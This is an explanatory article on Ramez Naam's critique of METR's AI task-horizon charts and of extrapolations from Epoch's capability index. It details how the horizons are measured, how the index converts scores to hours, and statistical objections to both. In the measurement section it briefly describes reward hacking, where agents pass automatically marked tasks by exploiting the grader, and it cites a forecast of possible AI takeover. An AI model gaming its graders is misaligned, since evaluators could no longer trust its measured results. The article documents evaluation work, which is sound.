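# Ramez Naam's case that influential AI progress charts and forecasts are wrong

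## The essay and the argument it makes

Ramez Naam, an American writer and investor, published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in his Substack newsletter on 21 November 2026. He argues that the best-known charts and forecasts of AI progress greatly overstate how much work AI can do on its own. His evidence comes from figures that OpenAI and Google both released that autumn on how AI performs on work inside the company. He says the success rates on this work fall far short of what the charts imply, and that the shortfall is growing. The dispute has attracted attention because many people take the same charts as a sign that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, could arrive in 2027.

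Naam is best known for other subjects. According to *About Ramez*, he came to the United States from Cairo at age three, trained as a computer scientist, and worked at Microsoft on early versions of Outlook, Internet Explorer and the Bing search engine. He has written five books, some of them science fiction, and now works on climate and clean energy as a speaker, investor and adviser. Two months before the charts essay, the blogger Noah Smith hosted Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), a sceptical piece on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process in which AI systems improve their successors, with each round helping the next. In his introduction, Smith credits Naam with foreseeing the solar and battery booms well before most people did, and describes him as normally a techno-optimist.

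On 2 April, before OpenAI's figures appeared, Naam wrote that fast recursive improvement to superintelligence did not seem likely. Because the figures fit a view he already held, his use of them deserves a close look, though his earlier view has no bearing on whether they are right.

### What a task horizon is

The dispute is about the task horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, the organisation behind the most famous of the charts, calls this a "time horizon".

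A bookkeeper takes a minute to file a receipt, an hour to check a month's bank statement against the books, and a week to draw up a shop's annual accounts. If an AI files nearly every receipt correctly, gets the monthly check right half the time, and almost never produces usable annual accounts, its 50% horizon is one hour. That is how long the check takes the bookkeeper; the AI might finish it in two minutes.

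Longer tasks give an AI more chances to go wrong, so its success rate falls as tasks lengthen. Anyone who wants it to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50% has to give it shorter jobs. If the same AI correctly handles 80% of the jobs that take a bookkeeper ten minutes, its 80% horizon is ten minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both horizons come from one curve of success against task length, at the points where it crosses 50% and 80%.

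A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. That is more than a fivefold difference on the same set of tests. Naam makes his headline comparisons at 80%, so his figures are not directly comparable with those on METR's 50% chart.

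Horizons also differ in where the tasks come from. METR measures benchmark horizons on test tasks it has prepared. Internal horizons are estimates from work that a company's staff gave to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves. Naam's central claim is that the benchmark horizons, and the extrapolations people draw from them, are dozens of times as long as the internal ones.

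METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses the abilities and safety of the most advanced AI systems, proposed the 50% horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Thompson (2026) observed in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that by March 2026 the resulting chart dominated discussion among people who think AI is the most important technology of their lifetime. The research group Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Where METR has not tested a model directly, analysts can estimate its METR horizon by converting its ECI score to hours. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows.

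### What prompted it

The immediate prompt for Naam's essay was OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. The report includes success rates for tasks that researchers chose to delegate to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that in October agents finished, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

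Google released its data with Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the model's safety measures in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that humans remain involved even where AI automates parts of the work.

Forecasters, meanwhile, were predicting faster progress. On 5 November, METR released an assessment of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which found that AI was probably speeding up the company's progress. A day later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The AI Futures Project also shortened its timelines.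 According to Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the project now gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026) collected these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, published the same day as OpenAI's report. In the starkest, Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at a little under 50%. SAR is the AI Futures Project's term for an AI that can take over AI research, though not necessarily other kinds of work. Naam's essay appeared three days after Mowshowitz's piece and cites both the AI Futures update and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

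### The argument in six steps

Naam argues largely through charts. Reconstructed as numbered premises leading to a conclusion, his case runs like this:

1. The charts and forecasts imply that AI has task horizons of many hours now and will have horizons of years soon.
2. Data from OpenAI and Google show what AI achieves on real work.
3. The horizons in the charts and the horizons in the company data are comparable.
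4. The gap between them is large.
5. The gap is widening.
6. Forecasters should therefore revise their predictions of imminent superintelligence.

Naam bases the "many hours now" in the opening premise on the ECI-to-hours conversion, which gives the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. For "years soon", he points to forecasts that AI will, during 2027, complete by itself tasks that would take a person years. METR measured neither. It marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable on the test suite behind its chart, so the 26.7 hours comes from other people extending the chart.

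The essay leaves some doubt about what Naam thinks is wrong. He writes at the start that METR measures benchmark performance, and that the *extrapolations* overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. A few paragraphs later he writes that company data demonstrate that "these charts are wrong". But a benchmark result can be accurate even if the same model does worse in an office. He can defend the claim in his next sentence, that the charts badly mislead people about AI's current capabilities and future growth. That is a serious complaint about how people read the charts.

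All of the numbers in the essay depend on the comparability premise. Naam can say that one horizon is so many times another only if an hour of human work and "success" each mean about the same thing in METR's tests and in OpenAI's records. He doesn't need the tasks to be similar, because he explains the gap by how they differ. He writes that evaluators have had to use offline data sets on which a machine can mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from the messiness of real work, even within computer science.

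Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it. The day before his essay appeared, METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The same report offers a reason why AI might improve faster on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is less well defined.

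Naam reports that at 80% success, the ECI-to-hours conversion, matched to the companies' models, gives time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, he gives ratios of 111 and 114.

The claim that the gap is widening matters because a large gap alone would do little damage to the forecasts. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart had horizons doubling every four months. If internal horizons were doubling equally fast, a 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or some 20 months (a rough calculation from those two numbers, not Naam's figure). Real work would then trail the benchmarks by less than two years, and somebody worried about superintelligence in late 2027 would worry about mid-2029 instead. If internal horizons are growing more slowly, the lag keeps lengthening, and the charts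 are a poor guide to the pace of progress as well as its present level.

Naam writes that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That is four months of data from one company, which isn't much for estimating a growth rate.

The last step, from the charts to the forecasts, needs separate support. Naam observes that other famous charts of a coming AI takeoff often use the same concept and data as METR's, and to that extent they share its faults. But the forecasts of November 2026 had another source. According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project used METR's findings at Anthropic to predict that AI would be superhuman at AI research in 2027. Those findings concern how fast a company is improving its models, so a forecaster could accept the full gap Naam claims and still be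 impressed by them.

Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, the company whose progress did most to shorten the forecasts. He says the company has not released anything with the detail and quality of OpenAI's data. He also complains that Anthropic forced METR to redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment, which he calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He wants AI developers to compete in publishing such information.

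### Concessions and objections

Naam concedes that the capabilities in the company data are impressive. He describes the people at METR, the AI Futures Project and similar organisations as competent, dedicated and honest, says he has learned from them, and grants that many of their predictions have been "stunningly accurate". He does not blame them for the charts, writing that everyone, including himself, was building models without real-world data. In his September essay, he had also admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be the next to do so.

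Naam's concession that these forecasters have so often been right fits a little awkwardly with his title, and a reader may ask why they would be wrong now. Naam answers that the data to test them on real work did not exist before. Now that it does, he wants the field to turn from theory to empirical study.

In an addendum to the essay he responds to three objections:

- **ECI may be the wrong measure.** The 26.7 hours and the ratios of 33 and 41 all pass through Epoch AI's index. If ECI scores convert badly into hours of human work, those figures are unsound, although the comparison with AI 2027 does not depend on them.
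- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** With internal data from OpenAI and Google only, the gap could reflect the models that those two companies were using, while the best AI elsewhere does much better on real work.
- **Some tasks may be impossible.** Researchers may hand an agent work that no person could complete either, and each such failure lowers the measured success rate. An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to this: if more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would never reach 80%.

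## How METR measures the length of task an AI can complete

The meaning of Naam's ratios depends on whom METR times, what kind of work it times them on, and what it counts as success. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI on each task several times, scores the results by computer and fits a curve to them. It has enlarged the set of tasks since 2025 but kept the same basic procedure.

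### The tasks and the people

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, nearly all from a collection called HCAST, take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, and METR rates each at eight hours.

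One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to infer from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a script that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

To find out how long such work takes, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asked them to work as quickly as they could. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR calculates the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single slow worker distorts less than an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.

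METR leaves failed attempts out of this average. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. So if half the professionals who tried a task failed, the time METR assigns to it may reflect only the half who succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no human attempts to use and relied on its researchers' estimates.

### Running and marking the AI

A language model by itself only produces text, so METR puts it inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results of each step back to it. METR first tunes this scaffold on a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the model six independent times on each task in the main set (the 2025 paper used about eight runs). Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

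A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Where a task produces a score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. A run in which an agent does most of the task but falls just short counts as a failure.

An agent can sometimes pass an automatically marked task by exploiting the marking program instead of doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for this both by hand and by computer, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the results. The whole exercise usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

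### The curve and its slope

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. With $t$ for the human time of a task, the predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR estimates two numbers for each AI, $h$ and $\beta$, choosing the values that best match the AI's successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope, $\beta$, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by $2^{\beta}$. METR fits success against the logarithm of human time, so only the ratio of $t$ to $h$ matters, and going from one minute to two reduces the odds by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

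Many tasks come in families of close variants, and METR weights them so that a large family does not dominate. For example, 25 variants of one task count as much as five unrelated tasks.

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the bracket is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. The ratio between an AI's 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on the slope $\beta$.

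The two horizons that tdo posted for GPT-5, 137 minutes and 25 minutes, determine its whole curve. Their ratio of 5.5 gives a slope of about 0.81. The other three rows below are calculated using that slope; METR did not measure them.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
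| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve is shallow, so GPT-5 still has about a one in four chance of completing a full day's work, while its 99% horizon, by the same arithmetic, would be only half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the estimate.

Naam's comparisons at 80% depend on the slope as well as on $h$. The 2025 paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 1 and 0.77. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They confirmed an earlier finding from METR's research notes that a single slope shared by all the AIs generally predicts unseen results better than a separate slope for each. If all the AIs do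 share one slope, the 80% chart is the 50% chart moved down by a fixed factor and adds no information about growth.

METR says that an AI's results on tasks at its 50% horizon fall somewhere between an even chance on every task and certain success on half of them with certain failure on the other half. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Across all the AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if each run had an independent chance of success. Running an agent again on a task it has just failed is therefore less likely to help than a 50% success rate suggests.

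The curve also does not explain why success falls with length. A natural explanation is that longer tasks give more chances to go wrong, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves cannot establish how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, and that doing so requires repeated runs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and compared its logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves ranked the models alike and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient form and the horizons as summaries specific to one benchmark.

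### How fast the horizons have grown

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days over that period, or about every seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, it grows roughly 3.4-fold a year. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

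Even then there were signs of a faster pace. The doubling time for 2024 models alone was 143 days, and o3 was clearly above the long-run trend line.

METR has more confidence in this growth rate than in the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's horizon, but the growth rate would be about the same.

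In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of the test. It added HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, and repaired or dropped tasks that had confusing instructions or marking errors, or that agents could pass by reward hacking. It also moved the tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring, but less so than similar results from a fresh test would have been, because the two versions share many tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 155 of the old version's 170 tasks are among the 228 in the new one.

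METR made another correction in March. It had discovered that an extra penalty term in its fitting procedure kept the procedure from finding the best-fitting values of $h$ and $\beta$, so it removed the term and revised its measurements.

The latest doubling time comes from press coverage of METR's November update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a figure of about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow about tenfold a year. The original paper's headline figure was seven months, though some of the coverage attributes a doubling time of four months to the original chart. Four months is close to the rate for recent models.

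### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark saturates when the best AI systems pass so many of its tasks that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated and that it would have to design longer tasks.

Saturation makes METR's estimates less precise, as with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March 2026 that METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task in the original suite.

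METR needs many tasks that the AI mostly fails, and many that it mostly passes, to locate the point where success falls to 50%. Few tasks are long enough for a model with a horizon of around 12 hours to mostly fail them. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the data at random, first the task families, then the tasks within them, then the runs, and refitting the curve each time. If a sample leaves out several of the long tasks that the AI failed, nothing in the remaining data brings the curve down, and the estimated 50% point is far beyond the length of the longest task. The interval therefore extends much further above the central estimate than below it.

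The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the uncertainty about this one model is equivalent to about 13 months of progress.

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. The longest on record at the time was about five hours, from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take its 12-hour result literally, but it convinced her that her forecasts were much too conservative.

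In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the old chart, and included its warning about estimates above 16 hours. For newer models, analysts used the ECI-to-hours conversion.

### The update of 20 November 2026

In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. In the rest of the title, they write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

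The human times for the much longer tasks in the new suite are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring them would be very expensive. In the earlier work, METR typically had about four people attempt each task. If each spent a working month of 167 hours on a task, four attempts would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human time behind the 2025 paper. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in that paper, METR would need to pay for about twice as many hours to get four successful ones. Kinniment and colleagues include a section of robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated difficulty and timed people.

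With longer tasks, the chart can show longer time horizons. Faisal, again citing The Information, reports that recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast.

Faisal does not state the success rate. If it is METR's usual 50%, and the 50% horizon is still four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be about seven to ten hours. That is well short of the 26.7 hours Naam uses for the best models of 1 September, and would make his gap considerably smaller. This is a rough calculation from a second-hand figure, and the ratio may not hold on the new tasks.

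METR also gave the models work that calls for judgment. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Even here, models have improved. METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". This doesn't fully match Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps a design can barely pass and still be useless to a researcher.

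METR's method is hard to apply to judgment tasks because no program can mark them, and a grade like "borderline above the bar" can't be plotted on an axis of hours. The exponential line in the new chart therefore describes tasks with a checkable answer. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on judgment tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and well-known sceptic of fast AI timelines, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

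### Criticisms of the chart

Most of the statistical criticism does not overturn the growth rate, but casts more doubt on the time horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined METR's treatment of human times as exact. Some of these times are based on only a few attempts, and others are guesses because nobody completed the task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, compared with about one in eight in the original suite.

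ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons moved more:

- Allowing for the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

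The public data don't show whether METR tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for shorter tasks, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

These corrections are all far smaller than a factor of 33, but they would matter a good deal to someone deciding whether a model's horizon is 12 hours or 25.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption in METR's formula that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and was close to METR's assumption elsewhere. So an AI whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps on the chart. Their version predicted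 results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, with most of the improvement coming from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

A horizon that falls inside this flat stretch is unreliable, because a slight improvement in the AI can change it a lot. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside this stretch. The problem affects METR's tasks and may not exist in other kinds of work, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact ratio between a horizon of many hours and one of a few minutes.

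The statisticians also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's original points, and were closer to them than the statisticians' own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good index of ability even where its hours are distorted. The statisticians do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same pattern as shorter ones. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty might flatten out again or climb steeply.

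Another common complaint is that the chart covers little besides software. METR agrees that its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work it found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method doesn't work. For video understanding, METR found that how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed.

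The objection most relevant to Naam's case is that the people METR timed were new to each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes a small experiment on real changes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a two-hour task on METR's scale could take someone who maintains the code 7 to 24 minutes.

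METR accepts the point and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. It advises people to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. This is a fair answer to a misreading of the chart, but comparing METR's hours with hours estimated inside a company is still a problem. If the company's researchers estimate how long they themselves would take, the two figures can differ greatly even when the AI's abilities are the same.

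How human task times are measured can also affect the growth rate. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from large open-source projects, and found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days. The benchmark's human times are estimates for people who already know the code. METR suggests that these estimates may be too short for the easier problems in particular, which would exaggerate the growth.

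### What METR claims for the chart

METR defines a horizon more narrowly than people usually interpret it. METR warns that a horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people, or many copies of an AI, could work on them in parallel.

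METR also does not claim that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do a professional's daily work. It cites the contractors' lack of context, the narrow range of tasks, and the fact that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In the 2025 paper, METR rated its tasks for "messiness" using 16 factors, such as whether the surroundings change while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. That paper, METR's first on the subject, therefore already contained much of Naam's explanation for the gap.

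However, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* does project that the 50% horizon will reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continues. It warns that results on real work might differ. The 2027 forecasts that Naam attacks go far beyond this projection.

METR also wrote that even if its absolute numbers were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that can complete a large share of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks.

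## How the chart is extended to newer models and future years

METR's old chart ends with a model it added in May 2026. People extend the chart to newer and future models in two ways. Some analysts convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project projected the horizons of future models from the trend in past ones. Naam attacks both methods. The conversion could go wrong because it depends on how well test scores translate into hours for existing models, and the projection could go wrong because it depends on how fast AI will improve.

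### How Epoch AI builds the index

No single benchmark can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one. The older model scores near zero on a test hard enough for the newer one, and the newer model scores close to 100% on an easier test. Epoch AI therefore links 41 benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. If the same models score 80% on one test and 30% on another, the second test is harder. Epoch can then put a model that took only the hard test on the same scale as one that took only the easy test.

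The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its safety researchers helped to write. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

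A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above that level scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, this three-unit gap would produce a bigger difference in score.

METR's curve has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the time a human takes as the difficulty. But METR has that time for each task before it tests an AI, while Epoch has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores it has.

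The benchmark scores alone do not fix the scale. If Epoch added ten to every capability and every difficulty, all the predicted scores would stay the same. So Epoch sets two values by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. GPT-5's value was 2.7 in an earlier version, as Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability* (2026), a long critique of how people measure AI progress. A 10% difference between two models' ECIs is therefore meaningless, though a ten-point difference might mean something.

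The data are also sparse. By Lewis's count, Epoch has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch has since changed its statistical model to get better-justified intervals, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026).

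### From index points to hours

METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release, or skip it. Epoch's index usually covers more models, and when Epoch launched it, scores on the index predicted METR's 50% horizons very well. So an analyst can take the models that have both numbers, plot the logarithm of the horizon against ECI, and draw a straight line through the points. The horizon of an untested model is then

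$$H = H_0 \cdot 2^{(C - C_0)/k}$$

where $C$ is the model's ECI, $C_0$ and $H_0$ are the ECI and horizon of a reference point on the line, and $k$ is the number of ECI points that correspond to one doubling of the horizon. According to the FAQ for Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, $k$ was roughly five at launch.

Naam links to a post on X by the writer Benjamin Todd as an example of such extrapolation. In his caption, Naam describes his own figure of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September as a "reconstruction" of the frontier from ECI.

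An earlier conversion shows how far off the method can be. In December 2025, Aigazine reported Epoch's estimates for three new models. METR has measured all three, and its figures on the revised test it released in January 2026 are on the right.

| Model | 50% horizon estimated from ECI | 50% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
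| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

The conversion's estimate was about a third too high for Gemini 3 Pro and nearly half too low for Claude Opus 4.5. It also ranked first the model that came last. Some of the error may come from METR's revision of its test.

The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.92, meaning that the line accounts for 92% of the variation in log horizon. An $R^2$ this high still allows sizable errors, because the horizons in such a fit range from minutes to hours. If they were spread evenly over eight doublings, say from one minute to about four hours, the typical error would be about 0.65 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.6 (our calculation). The errors in the table are about that size.

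Errors grow beyond the range of the fitted models. If $s$ is the typical scatter of $n$ models around the line and $\bar{C}$ is their average ECI, the standard error for a new model with score $C$ is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(C-\bar{C})^2}{\sum_i (C_i-\bar{C})^2}}$$

The last term is zero for a model with an average score and increases with the square of the distance from the average. For eight models spread evenly over ten ECI points, the error is $1.06s$ in the middle of the range and about $1.7s$ at 7.5 points above the highest score. These errors are in doublings, so an error of one doubling means the estimate in hours is off by a factor of two. The formula also applies only if the relationship stays linear, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it sometimes doesn't, even within METR's measured range.

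The conversion is even less reliable at 80% success. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used a version of the index that Anthropic calculates with its own extra benchmarks, and reported an $R^2$ above 0.99 for the 50% horizon but a looser relationship for the 80% horizon. It predicted that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, would have a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours.

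The 50% and 80% horizons can grow at very different rates, as they did between two models that METR did measure. Claude Opus 4.6 is five ECI points above Claude Opus 4.5. According to Lewis, its 50% horizon is almost two and a half times as long (719 minutes against 293), but its 80% horizon is only 40% longer. Based on this one comparison, the 50% horizon doubles about every four ECI points and the 80% horizon about every ten.

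To estimate how much this matters for Naam's 26.7 hours, we start from the predicted 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7, which has an ECI of 155.9, and move up to Fable 5, at 162.5. The table shows the result for several values of $k$, and how often horizons would double for each if the best ECI rises by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports. We calculated all the figures in the table ourselves.

| ECI points per doubling | Time for the horizon to double | Fable 5's 80% horizon |
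|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 months | 6 hours |
| 4 | 3.4 months | 8 hours |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 12 hours |
| 2 | 1.7 months | 25 hours |

Only the bottom row comes close to 26.7 hours, and it would require horizons to double twice as fast as METR's latest reported rate of once every 3.6 months. Naam's figure could still be right if a model released in late August scored much higher than Fable 5, or if the 2.6 hours is too low. But the longest 80% horizon METR had measured by April was about three hours, so 26.7 hours is about three doublings beyond the data. The uncertainty in Fable 5's ECI score alone would change its horizon by a factor of 1.6 in either direction in the top row, and three in the bottom row.

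In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published on 24 October, Todd himself wrote that his forecast of a six-hour 80% horizon by the end of the year seemed on track. He presumably meant horizons METR would publish rather than ones converted from ECI, but his statement is still hard to reconcile with a horizon of 26.7 hours almost two months earlier.

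The problem is less serious for Naam's headline ratios, which compare the companies' data with estimates for their own models. If Naam used the same internal estimates throughout, working backwards from his captions suggests that he credits OpenAI's model with about 6.6 hours and Google's with about 6.2. Both figures are close to the top row of the table.

The conversion also has to be updated whenever the index changes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated its internal index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. This shifted all the scores slightly, so *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* refit the line before making a prediction. A conversion based on an older version of the index can give the wrong number of hours even if both sets of scores are sound.

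### "Is ECI exponential?"

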